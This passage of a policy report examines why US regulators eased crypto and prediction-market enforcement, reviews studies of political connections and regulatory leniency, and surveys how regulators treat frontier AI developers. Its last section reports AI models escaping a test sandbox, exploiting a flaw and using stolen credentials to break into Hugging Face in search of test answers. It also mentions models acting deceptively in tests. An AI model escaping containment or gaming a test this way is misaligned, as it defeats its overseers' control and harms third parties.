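It also suggests that money gave these companies time. BlockFi, a crypto lender that investors had valued at $3 billion, agreed in February 2022 to pay the SEC and state regulators $100 million over accounts that paid interest on customers' crypto. The SEC sued Gemini over a similar product in January 2023. Gemini fought, and three years later the SEC dropped the case without a penalty. According to Bloomberg's *SEC to Dismiss Winklevoss' Gemini Crypto Lending Lawsuit* (2026), the agency said customers had got all their crypto back and Gemini had settled with New York. Those are reasonable grounds, but they helped Gemini only because it had not already settled with the SEC.

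Binance and Tron, the two defendants in the table accused of fraud, were both rich and had both done business with the president's family, so their cases don't show whether wealth or connections mattered more. A rich defendant accused of fraud who had no such ties would be a better test. The closest example is Richard Heart, founder of the HEX token, whom the SEC accused of raising more than $1 billion and spending some of it on luxury goods. But a judge dismissed that case in February 2025, finding that the SEC had not shown it had jurisdiction. The SEC then let the deadline for a new complaint pass, a decision that may have had nothing to do with Heart's money.

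Outside crypto, wealth doesn't seem to have helped defendants much. The SEC dropped only 4% of its other cases, though some of the defendants were surely rich too.

### Did the law or the staff change?

Congress had not changed the law when the SEC began dropping cases. Lawyers at Goodwin (2025) noted that the dismissals came in the administration's first 60 days, while the agency was still waiting for Congress to write a framework for crypto. The GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar), became law in July 2025, after all seven dismissals. The CLARITY Act, a broader bill to regulate crypto markets, had not passed by late October 2026.

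The people interpreting the law changed. Alex Thorn, head of research at Galaxy, argued in Benzinga's *Trump-Appointed SEC Chair Leads Crypto Policy Pivot, But Not Everyone's A Fan* that Gensler's cases relied on contested readings of securities law, and that "if you overturn the premises, the cases fall away". Galaxy invests in crypto companies, so Thorn is not neutral. But his argument also explains why the SEC brought fewer crypto fraud cases. The SEC can sue over fraud only where a security is involved, so officials who think fewer tokens are securities will see fewer frauds they can pursue. About 24 of the SEC's 33 crypto cases in 2024 alleged fraud, and the new leaders brought eight fraud cases in 2025 after they took over.

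A new reading of the law doesn't explain why the SEC made its dismissals permanent. The agency said it was stepping back while a task force reconsidered how securities law applies to crypto. But CoinDesk pointed out that in some cases it left itself no way to sue again if it later decided the tokens were securities.

Court rulings played a larger part with prediction markets. A judge had ruled for Kalshi on election contracts two months before the 2024 election, so the CFTC may have dropped its appeal simply because it expected to lose. But no court had ruled on sports contracts when the agency allowed them.

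Staff shortages are a poor explanation for the timing of the SEC's retreat from crypto. Bloomberg Government counted 44 SEC enforcement actions from Inauguration Day to the end of June 2025, against 48 in the same months of 2024, so the agency was still working at close to its usual pace. According to Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025), new stand-alone cases of all kinds fell by 27% in the fiscal year to September 2025, less than half the percentage drop in crypto cases in calendar 2025.

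Big crypto lawsuits used a lot of staff. Cornerstone Research found that an average of 8.3 SEC lawyers worked on each crypto case under Gensler, compared with 5.9 under Clayton. A short-staffed agency could therefore have saved a fair amount of work by dropping some, but it rarely dropped big cases in other industries, which would also have saved work. Staffing may matter more in later years, because investigations that aren't opened in 2025 can't lead to lawsuits in 2027. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* (2026) says the smaller workforce could have lasting effects.

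### Campaign money

The election explains the timing best, but investors' money may have affected the election. Fairshake is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It and two sister committees spent about $130 million on the 2024 congressional races. The largest donors were Coinbase and Ripple, which the SEC was suing at the time, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Each gave more than $40 million. Andreessen Horowitz had backed Coinbase early, and its stake was worth billions of dollars when Coinbase went public. Some of the profit from a venture investment could thus pay for a campaign to change the government that was suing the company.

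Insurance Journal's *SEC's 'Demolition' of Crypto Enforcement Met With Cheers as Well as Jeers* (2025) overstates crypto's role by describing it as the industry that "bankrolled the Republican Party's return to majority power". Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, and the president chooses the SEC's chairman. It also spent about $10 million supporting each of two Democratic Senate candidates, in Arizona and Michigan. It spent the most, about $40 million, against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, but Republicans ended up with 53 of the 100 seats and would have had a majority without Ohio.

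Fairshake may have mattered more for what politicians learned from it. Senators who watched Brown lose can see the risk of criticising the industry without hearing from it directly.

Party loyalty doesn't explain the SEC's reversal very well, because the SEC pursued well-funded crypto companies during Trump's first term. In October 2019 it stopped the messaging company Telegram from issuing tokens to investors who had paid $1.7 billion for them. Trump had said that cryptocurrencies were based on "thin air". In July 2024 he promised a Bitcoin conference that he would fire Gensler on his first day in office. In between, the industry had gained millions of customers and started to spend heavily on politics. Private capital helped pay for that growth, so it probably contributed to the reversal, though nobody can say how much.

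### The president's family businesses

Trump had also entered the industry himself. In 2024 he and his sons announced World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that later issued a stablecoin called USD1. MGX used USD1 to pay for its $2 billion stake in Binance, weeks before the SEC dropped its case against the exchange. The deal gave Binance both outside investment and a tie to the president. Protess and colleagues reported that it should earn the Trumps tens of millions of dollars a year.

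Eric Trump co-founded American Bitcoin, a crypto mining company. Donald Trump Jr. and the Winklevoss brothers' investment firm have invested in it. The president's media company has planned investment funds with Crypto.com, which announced in March 2025 that the SEC had closed an investigation into it. The media company later said it would also offer prediction markets through Crypto.com. Donald Trump Jr. also has ties to the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket.

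The White House denies that any of this creates a conflict of interest. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Trump's policies were keeping his promise to make the United States "the crypto capital of the world". A World Liberty spokesman said the company had no influence on policy. Peirce said SEC officials looked at the facts of each case and not at "who the person knows".

The family's interests would give officials a reason to be lenient towards crypto companies in general, including the six defendants with no known ties to the family whose cases the SEC eased. But Peirce and Uyeda wanted fewer crypto cases years before World Liberty existed, so their views can't have come from the family's interests. The CFTC's inquiry into Polymarket is also harder to explain by those interests alone.

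### FTX and famous investors

Well-known investors could also affect enforcement much earlier, when staff decide whom to suspect. FTX raised nearly $2 billion from backers that included the venture firm Sequoia Capital, the asset manager BlackRock, the Singaporean state fund Temasek and a Canadian teachers' pension plan. When it failed in November 2022, billions of dollars in customer money were missing, and neither the SEC nor the CFTC had brought a case against it. Both sued about a month later.

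Officials may have assumed that investors like these had checked the company. Temasek said afterwards that it had spent about eight months doing so. FTX's good relations with regulators may in turn have reassured the investors. Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's chairman, told senators that he had met FTX's representatives ten times in fourteen months, mostly to discuss an application to change how it handled trades.

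There are simpler reasons why the agencies missed the fraud. FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas and officially barred Americans from it, and only a few insiders knew that the money was gone. Some regulators had noticed other problems. In August 2022 the agency that insures US bank deposits told FTX's American affiliate to stop suggesting that the agency insured customers' money, and the Texas securities regulator was also investigating. The SEC took action against BlockFi and Coinbase despite their famous backers. FTX shows that good investors can miss a huge fraud, which is a reason for regulators not to rely on them, but it is weak evidence that regulators did rely on them.

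The SEC has done little to make such endorsements more careful. Cornerstone Research counted three FTX-related cases in 2024, against an audit firm, a compliance firm and a former investment adviser, but none against the venture funds.

### Comparing the explanations

New leadership fits more of both agencies' records than any other explanation, and it is the only one that accounts for the two changing course within months of each other. It is weakest at explaining which defendants got relief. Defendants' ability to keep litigating and their ties to the president fit that pattern better. The size of an industry's funding is the weakest explanation.

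| Explanation | Facts that fit | Facts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Size of private capital | The SEC brought fewer cases per venture deal during the boom | Cases peaked the year after funding did; the SEC stopped Telegram's $1.7 billion offering; the CFTC also helped PredictIt, which had hardly any investors |
| Money to keep litigating | Gemini fought and paid the SEC nothing, while BlockFi settled early for $100 million | Ripple fought for years and still paid its $125 million penalty in full |
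| Money spent on politics | Trump reversed his view of crypto as the industry became a large donor | Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race; Peirce and Uyeda objected to the cases before it started spending |
| Election and new leaders | Both agencies changed course soon after January 2025; earlier dissents predicted the SEC's change | Trump's first SEC sued crypto firms regularly; the new one eased two fraud cases against rich defendants |
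| Change in the law | The CFTC dropped its appeal after losing in court | Congress passed no crypto law until after the SEC's dismissals; the SEC was doing reasonably well in court |
| Lack of staff | Both agencies shrank; SEC cases outside crypto also fell later | The SEC filed nearly as many cases as usual in early 2025; the CFTC found lawyers to sue states |
| Ties to the president | The SEC eased all eight cases against defendants with ties; CFTC officials who questioned companies with ties lost their posts | Six eased cases involved no known ties; some ties came after the relief; the CFTC is investigating Polymarket |

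## What do studies of many firms find?

The 23 crypto cases that the SEC inherited are too few to separate the effect of a defendant's wealth from that of its connections. Researchers who study thousands of companies over decades are better able to do this, and most find that regulators treat companies with political value more leniently. Their estimates of the difference range from a few percent to more than half. But they usually measured political value by jobs, donations or lobbying, and rarely by who had invested in the company.

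Companies that face fewer cases may have broken fewer rules, so the better studies look for a separate sign of misconduct or compare companies that had the advantage by chance with companies that didn't.

### Large employers

A company may get lenient treatment without asking for it. Voters punish politicians for job losses, and politicians control the SEC's budget and appointments. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Heese 2014) therefore tests whether the agency goes easier on companies with many workers. It covers 11,400 listed US companies from 1982 to 2012, or 93,207 company-years (one company in one year). According to the SEC, companies misstated their accounts in 694 of those company-years.

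Companies with many workers also tend to have large assets, and the SEC pursues companies with large assets more often. To separate the effects of workforce and assets, Heese matched companies in the top quarter by number of employees with companies outside that quarter that had similar assets, accounting warning signs, political donations and distance from an SEC office. The SEC acted in 0.5% of the large employers' company-years and 1.3% of the matched companies', a gap of about 60%. Heese reports a smaller effect, 31%, by comparing the large employers with the average for the whole sample.

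The large employers' accounts looked worse than those of smaller employers, so better behaviour doesn't seem to explain the gap. Heese also ran the comparison only on companies whose shareholders had sued them, because private lawyers have no reason to protect jobs. Even among these, the SEC was less likely to act against the large employers.

Some SEC officials have defended such restraint as a way to protect workers. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement, said that charging a whole company can harm innocent employees, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose staff lost their jobs after the government prosecuted it. But concern for workers shouldn't depend on the election calendar, and Heese found that the effect was stronger in presidential election years for companies based in closely fought states with many electoral votes. It was also stronger for big local employers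 in districts with high unemployment, if the district's member of Congress sat on a committee that oversees the SEC.

The timing is approximate because Heese dates each case by the year of the misstatement, not the year the SEC acted. The data also leave out closed investigations, so they can't show where in the process large employers benefit. Large employers did receive fewer comment letters, in which SEC staff question a company's published accounts, so some of the difference may arise very early. Heese also calculated that a hidden difference between the matched companies could undo the result if it changed the odds of being a large employer by a little more than 1.55 times. The finding is therefore fairly solid, but it could still be due to something the data left out.

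### Connections won by luck

Donations are harder to study than jobs because companies choose whether to make them. A company that expects trouble with regulators may donate more, which would make donations look useless. A careful, well-run company may also donate more, which would make donations look more useful than they are. Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, addressed this by using close elections.

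1. They collected the donations that listed companies made to candidates for Congress from 1980 to 2010. Companies give through political action committees, or PACs.
2. They kept only the races that the winner won by less than five percentage points, about 8% of all races.
3. For each company, they divided the number of its candidates who won such races by the number who won or lost them. A company that backed four of these candidates and saw three win scores 0.75.
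4. They compared the scores with the companies' penalties under the Clean Air Act in the following year. They allowed for each company's usual level of penalties, for nationwide changes from year to year, and for things like size and debt.

The method works if companies can't tell in advance who will win a close race. A company whose candidate narrowly won should then be much like one whose candidate narrowly lost, so any later difference in penalties comes from having that candidate in Congress. Heitz and colleagues found that companies gave about half their money in these races to the eventual winner, whether the margin was one point or four, so the companies don't seem to have known who would win.

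The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the act, investigated lucky and unlucky companies about equally often, but the lucky ones received fewer penalties and paid smaller fines. A typical increase in the luck score (about 0.32) reduced total penalties by roughly 4.4%.

Cleaner factories can't easily explain this. Air monitors within two miles of the companies' plants recorded no clear difference for six of seven pollutants, and the connected companies may have emitted slightly more of the seventh, carbon monoxide. Penalties also rose after a politician connected to a company lost office. The benefit was larger when the politician was senior, led the party or sat on a committee that oversees or funds the EPA, and when the company was a big donor or had its headquarters in the politician's state.

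Violations and the share that the EPA noticed stayed about the same, while the share it punished fell, which is the pattern forbearance should produce. The study doesn't show how this happened. A politician might have called the agency, or its staff might have held back without a call.

The 4.4% estimate also covers only the value of winning a few more close races to a company that already donates, not the value of all its connections. Most companies paid no penalty in a typical year, so a percentage change in the average is only a rough guide. Heitz and colleagues got a similar result from special elections, which are harder to predict, but they had only 27 close ones. Their data stop in 2010, when super PACs appeared and made donors harder to identify. At the time, a company could give a candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle, so nobody can safely scale the estimate up to the sums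 that crypto companies gave Fairshake.

### Donations, lobbying and the SEC

The SEC also seems to punish connected companies less. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that companies with long-term connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face an enforcement action, and paid smaller penalties if they did. The link was stronger for donations to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC. The companies chose these connections rather than gaining them by luck in a close election, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the pattern.

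By contrast, *Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) found that the SEC reviewed connected companies' accounts more often through comment letters, raised more issues with them and assigned more senior staff. The paper concluded that this is inconsistent with capture.

The findings of extra reviews and lighter enforcement are compatible. SEC staff may be willing to question a connected company but unwilling to punish it, much as the EPA investigated connected companies as often as others but fined them less. Or the letters may lead companies to correct their accounts before a mistake becomes an enforcement case. Fewer enforcement actions would then be a sign of good supervision. Large employers got fewer letters and connected companies got more, so being a large employer and having connections probably help companies in different ways.

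Lobbying may also help a company hide misconduct for longer. Yu and Yu (2008), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, studied large corporate frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Companies that lobbied went undetected for 117 days longer than those that didn't, and regulators were 38% less likely to be the ones who caught them. Fraudulent companies spent 77% more on lobbying than honest ones, and 29% more during the fraud than at other times.

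Delaying the detection of fraud can be worth far more to a company than it spends on lobbying. Yu and Yu estimate that a 90-day delay is worth $36.5 million to a company that spends $2 million a year on lobbying during a two-year fraud, because its share price falls later. A delay also gives managers more time to sell their own shares before the price falls. During the fraud, insiders at lobbying companies sold about four times as many shares as insiders at other companies.

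These results concern whether violations are noticed, not whether they are knowingly let go. Companies that lobby may just be better at concealment, or have better accountants and lawyers. Yu and Yu could also study only frauds that were eventually discovered, so if lobbying kept some frauds hidden for good, the true effect is larger than their estimate.

### Banks and their examiners

Banks are useful to researchers because regulators inspect all of them, including those that have done nothing wrong. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2017) used data on every US commercial and savings bank and found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied. Each additional year of lobbying experience reduced the chance of a severe action by another 11.4%.

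There may be a good reason for this. Banks know more about their own finances than regulators do, and a sound bank may lobby to explain that it is sound. Lambert tested this by comparing how banks performed. If banks lobbied for this reason, those that lobbied should have done better than the rest. Instead, their risk of default was 12% higher and their return on assets was almost 50% lower. They also expanded faster before the 2008 crisis and ended up with more bad loans. In the Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a summary of the study, Lambert says that the results fit capture better but that it is hard to rule out sharing information as part of the motive.

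Weak banks also have more reason to lobby, so weakness may lead to lobbying rather than the reverse. The leniency would then be even more surprising, since regulators should act against weak banks more often. Lambert tried to remove this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how much a bank lobbies but shouldn't affect enforcement in any other way. The effect was strongest at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose rule on late fees helped Citibank in the 1990s.

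In many states, a federal agency and a state agency take turns examining the same bank on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) uses this rotation to compare the two agencies. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, based on things like its capital, earnings and management. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners, and the same banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examination.

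A bank's owners, wealth or connections can't explain the difference, because the bank is the same both times. Kalshi's dispute in Utah allows a similar comparison, although the state was the stricter regulator there. The leniency also seems to have done harm, as Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in the states with more lenient supervision.

The paper's explanation changed somewhat between its 2012 and 2013 versions. The first said that industry capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences. The second attributed the gap to how much regulators cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. It found no support for corruption, including the hope of a later job in banking. The later findings fit structural power and lack of resources better than bribery or personal ambition.

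According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so it leaves out the giant banks. A rating is also a much milder step than a lawsuit, although a poor rating can lead to formal action. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a set of research slides, uses the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis, on the grounds that which examiner a bank had when the crisis began was close to random.

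Private jobs may tempt officials more in other agencies. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) describes an estimate for agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent dealings with high-paying industries. In those agencies, 49% of regulators responded to the prospect of a private job, and gave up 7.4% of the wages they could have earned to keep that prospect open. They started fewer enforcement actions and wrote rules that cost companies less.

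This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about state bank examiners, since a small local bank can't offer the salaries that Wall Street or a crypto company can. Ambitious officials in some agencies may still bring tougher cases to impress law firms, but in the agencies this estimate covers, the softer response was more common. Conditions at the CFTC under Caroline Pham were similar, but an average across many officials can't show why any one of them made a decision.

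### Executives who donate

Most of these studies examine whether a company escaped a case. *Negation of Sanctions* (Fulmer, Knill and Yu, 2018) examines what happened to individual executives after the SEC had accused them of fraud. It covers 452 executives from 194 companies, in cases that ended by 2010.

Sanjay Kumar, former chief executive of Computer Associates, went to prison for 12 years over an accounting fraud of about $3.3 billion. His company made no political donations during the fraud. Joseph Nacchio, former chief executive of Qwest, received six years over a fraud of about $3.6 billion, and Qwest's PAC had donated an average of $119,200 a year. The full sample, which is stronger evidence than two cases, shows the same pattern. Among executives who donated, personally or through their company, 26.3% received both a prison sentence and a ban on running a public company, compared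 with 49% of those who did not donate.

After allowing for the size and type of the fraud and other differences, Fulmer and colleagues found that an extra $10,000 in annual donations was associated with a fine $38,416 lower, a prison sentence about four months shorter, and a ban about two months shorter. The reduction in the fine is more than a third of the median fine, which was about $100,000. The average fine was much higher, at $6.04 million, because a few fines were enormous.

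The main weakness is again that executives choose whether to donate, and only 22% of them did. To deal with this, Fulmer and colleagues used the share of a state's politicians who have daughters as an instrument for local executives' donations. Earlier research found that members of Congress with daughters vote more liberally, and executives tend to donate to politicians who share their views, so this share should affect how much they give. The method assumes that the share affects SEC penalties only through donations, which is doubtful. If having daughters makes politicians more liberal, it could also make them press agencies to be tougher, which would affect penalties regardless of donations.

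The part of the study most relevant to crypto is its analysis of how donors got lighter penalties. Their cases took longer and were more likely to end in a settlement. Penalties from judges were harsher than those in settlements by an average of $8.85 million and 3.28 years in prison, although the cases that reach a judge may also be the worst ones. Fulmer and colleagues cite a finding that slow SEC cases often end without a penalty, particularly after a new lawyer takes over or a new commissioner arrives. Gemini's case also ended without a penalty.

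They also found that companies tended to pay more when their executives paid less, so investors may bear part of a penalty that the guilty managers avoid.

### Foreign companies before an election

Political pressure can also increase enforcement, as long as the targets are companies that few voters care about. In *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, Cohen and Li (2021) studied 589 cases from 1985 to 2017 under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a US law against bribing foreign officials. Their sample included 8,677 listed companies with operations in the United States and abroad.

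Cohen and Li matched each foreign company with the state where it had the most subsidiaries. In the year before a Senate election there, the company was 23% more likely to face a bribery case. American companies showed no increase. Senate election dates vary by state and are known years ahead, so they can't depend on which companies have paid bribes. When the researchers assigned election dates at random, the effect disappeared.

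Officials had plenty of freedom to choose when to bring a case, since on average more than eight years passed between the bribe and the case. The pre-election cases also looked weaker. They were less likely to reach court, and their penalties were smaller relative to the bribes.

Foreign companies that competed closely with American ones were more likely to become targets. Companies in industries with a large share of a state's business establishments were less likely to face a case, especially just before an election. This measure describes the whole industry. A small oil company in Texas counts as locally important because Texas has many oil companies, even if it employs hardly anyone there.

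The 23% increase is small in absolute terms. Cohen and Li's estimates imply that a foreign company's chance of a case in a given year rose from about 0.6% to 0.75%. Their main example also fits only loosely, because the French oil company Total agreed to pay $245.2 million in May 2013, well over a year before the Texas Senate election of November 2014. The pattern doesn't show that a senator asked for anything. It fits Stigler's and Becker's idea that established companies want rules enforced against new rivals, though here the newcomers were foreign.

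### Where investors come in

None of the American studies above measures venture capital or other private backing. Nearly all of them cover listed companies, and venture-funded companies usually stay private for years. Kalshi and Polymarket wouldn't appear in Heese's data. As the table shows, a heavily funded start-up may not have the advantages that the researchers measured.

| Study | Advantage it measures | Does a heavily funded start-up have it? |
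|---|---|---|
| Heese | Many employees | Often not, as its valuation can be high while its staff is small |
| Heitz and colleagues | Friends in Congress, through PAC donations | Only if it has started donating |
| Correia, Yu and Yu, Lambert | Lobbying; for Correia, donations too | It can afford them, but may not bother |
| Fulmer and colleagues | Donations by executives and their companies | Founders can donate personally, as crypto's did |
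| Cohen and Li | An industry with many local establishments | Rarely, if the industry is new |

The studies give most support to an indirect effect, in which investors' money pays for lobbyists and donations that soften enforcement. They give less support to the idea that officials go easy on a company simply because investors have put billions into it.

Heese also found that, with the number of employees held constant, the SEC was more likely to act against younger companies, companies with more analysts following them, and companies whose stock market value was high relative to the value in their accounts. That last measure is the closest thing in the data to a start-up's large valuation. Fast-growing companies may misstate their accounts more often, so the result doesn't show that the SEC singles them out. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that a high valuation by itself protects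 a company.

Ownership seems to matter to enforcement. Heitz and colleagues mention research by Shive and Forster, who found that the EPA enforces the Clean Air Act differently against public and private companies but didn't establish why.

*Institutional Investors, Political Connections and Incidence of Corporate Fraud* (Wu, Johan and Rui, 2012) comes closer to measuring investors' backing. It uses 966 enforcement announcements that China's securities regulator and its two main stock exchanges made from 2003 to 2011. Listed companies were less likely to face enforcement if institutional investors, such as mutual funds, held a larger share of them, or if their chief executive or chairman had worked in the government or the military. Institutional ownership made more difference in state-owned companies and in regions with weaker legal systems, while political connections mattered more in private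 companies.

Wu and colleagues think the funds prevented fraud by watching managers closely. That is plausible, because a fund with a large stake has more to lose from a scandal than a small shareholder does. But enforcement records don't distinguish companies that behaved well from companies that committed fraud and were left alone by the authorities. The paper's published title, *Institutional Investors, Political Connections, and the Incidence of Regulatory Enforcement* (2016), is more careful on this point, since it refers to enforcement against fraud and the earlier title referred only to fraud.

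There are at least two other explanations. Funds may have bought shares in companies that already looked clean. The regulator may also have gone easier on companies that the funds owned, since it had been promoting mutual funds since 2000 and had reason to want their investments to succeed. Even if it did, Chinese mutual funds held only about 7.7% of the average company's domestic shares, whereas a few venture firms may own much of a start-up.

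A convincing test of whether private capital affects enforcement would need firms' funding to differ by chance, much as chance decides close elections. Suppose two start-ups sell the same unlicensed product, and one loses its funding because its main investor has run into unrelated trouble. If regulators then sue only the start-up that lost its funding, the money probably made the difference. Researchers would need many such pairs, and the data would be hard to get because private companies rarely publish their accounts.

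## How have regulators treated frontier AI developers so far?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have raised far more private capital than any crypto firm or prediction market. Until 2026, regulators mostly asked them questions or bargained with them. Then, after families blamed chatbots for deaths and AI agents escaped from tests, US states began suing developers and the FTC opened an industry-wide investigation, though fines are still rare.

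### The bargain over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control and turn the company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $30 billion, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't complete a restructuring by the end of the year.

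OpenAI is legally registered in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. The attorneys general of those states, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, protect charitable assets, so either could have asked a court to block the plan. The Associated Press' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) describes their powers over nonprofits as unique.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent months reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In September the two attorneys general told the company they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers. A recent lawsuit had alleged that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said he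 was "encouraged" by the talk and what the company had done since the lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

On 28 October 2025 both officials let the restructuring go ahead. In return they obtained several commitments:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
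- A safety committee reviews each model and can stop its release.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance, and must stay in California.

The foundation also received about 26% of a company that investors then valued at around $500 billion. Microsoft got about 27%.

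Critics had wanted Bonta, the attorney general, to do much more. In a petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website, they argued that OpenAI had violated its charitable status for years and that the attorney general was required to protect a charity's assets. If they were right, Bonta had less freedom to hold back than most regulators do. Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company would exist mainly on paper. At the time of the approval, nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's.

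The investors' deadline gave the attorneys general leverage, because OpenAI could lose billions of dollars by waiting. It also gave them a reason not to block the plan, since doing so could have badly hurt one of California's most valuable companies. Bonta counted OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the concessions he had won. He clearly valued the company's presence, as the theory of structural power would predict, but this doesn't show that he would otherwise have blocked the plan.

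The conditions may also have missed an important risk. The safety committee's most concrete power is to stop a release, and OpenAI's worst known accident, in July 2026, involved a model it had not yet released.

### Leniency from Washington

Federal officials first moved towards leniency with a small company, Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving people the means to post fake reviews, and some subscribers had generated thousands. Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling the feature.

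In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. That December the commission reopened and cancelled the Rytr order because it had decided that the original complaint did not show a violation, and that a tool isn't illegal just because some people might misuse it.

New leadership explains the FTC's reversal on Rytr much better than private capital does, because Rytr had nothing like a frontier developer's backing. Andrew Ferguson voted against the case in 2024 as a Republican commissioner, and by 2025 he was the FTC's chairman. As at the SEC, the change could have been predicted from a published dissent.

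Leniency towards Rytr could still help larger companies if it sets a precedent. A developer whose model can help a criminal could argue that it, too, only supplied a tool.

The Trump administration and Republicans in Congress have also tried to limit states' power to enforce their own AI laws. In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed barring states from enforcing these laws for ten years. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose the plan, according to his office, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told officials to list state laws they considered too burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

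An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The federal government must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, noted that a broad AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

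The order targets laws written specifically for AI. States also have older laws against unfair business practices, which apply to every company and would be much harder to override. Several states have chosen to use them.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC's stance changed in 2026 under the same leader. In September 2025 it had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they protected children who use chatbots as companions. It did so under its power to study markets, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of wrongdoing.

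The FTC has opened an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI might pose to consumers, which could lead to lawsuits. A senior official described it on 30 September 2026, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The companies had tried to show that they could police themselves. Technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord at the White House only a day earlier, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. But the FTC had begun its work that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

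On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that they covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The marketing material matters because the FTC can act against deception, so it would not need a new AI law to pursue a company that advertised strong safeguards it didn't have.

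Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the day the company was pitching one of the largest stock market listings in history to investors. Anthropic had already warned in its prospectus that it would probably remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC said that people at other AI companies had received demands too, but didn't name them.

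Anthropic's complaint has some basis. Earlier in the year it had quarrelled with the Defense Department over limits on the military use of its models. In October a presidential task force, which Ferguson co-chairs, ordered the whole industry to report incidents immediately, in response to what Axios called the company's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Politics may therefore have increased the attention Anthropic received. It is a weaker explanation for the investigation as a whole, which began after several companies' unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

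The prospect of a huge stock market listing did not delay the FTC's demand for documents. But that demand is an early step, and the public can't yet tell how willing the agency is to take these companies to court.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The accident that most changed regulators' attitudes began in July 2026 as an OpenAI test of how good its models were at hacking. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

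KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models then found and exploited an unknown flaw in the package service. They worked their way through OpenAI's research computers and found one connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

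Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days and opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Why California's AI law didn't apply

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the power to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

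California's first AI safety law did not require the attack on Hugging Face to be reported. A company must report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the state concluded that the attack fell below that threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). KQED also found that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

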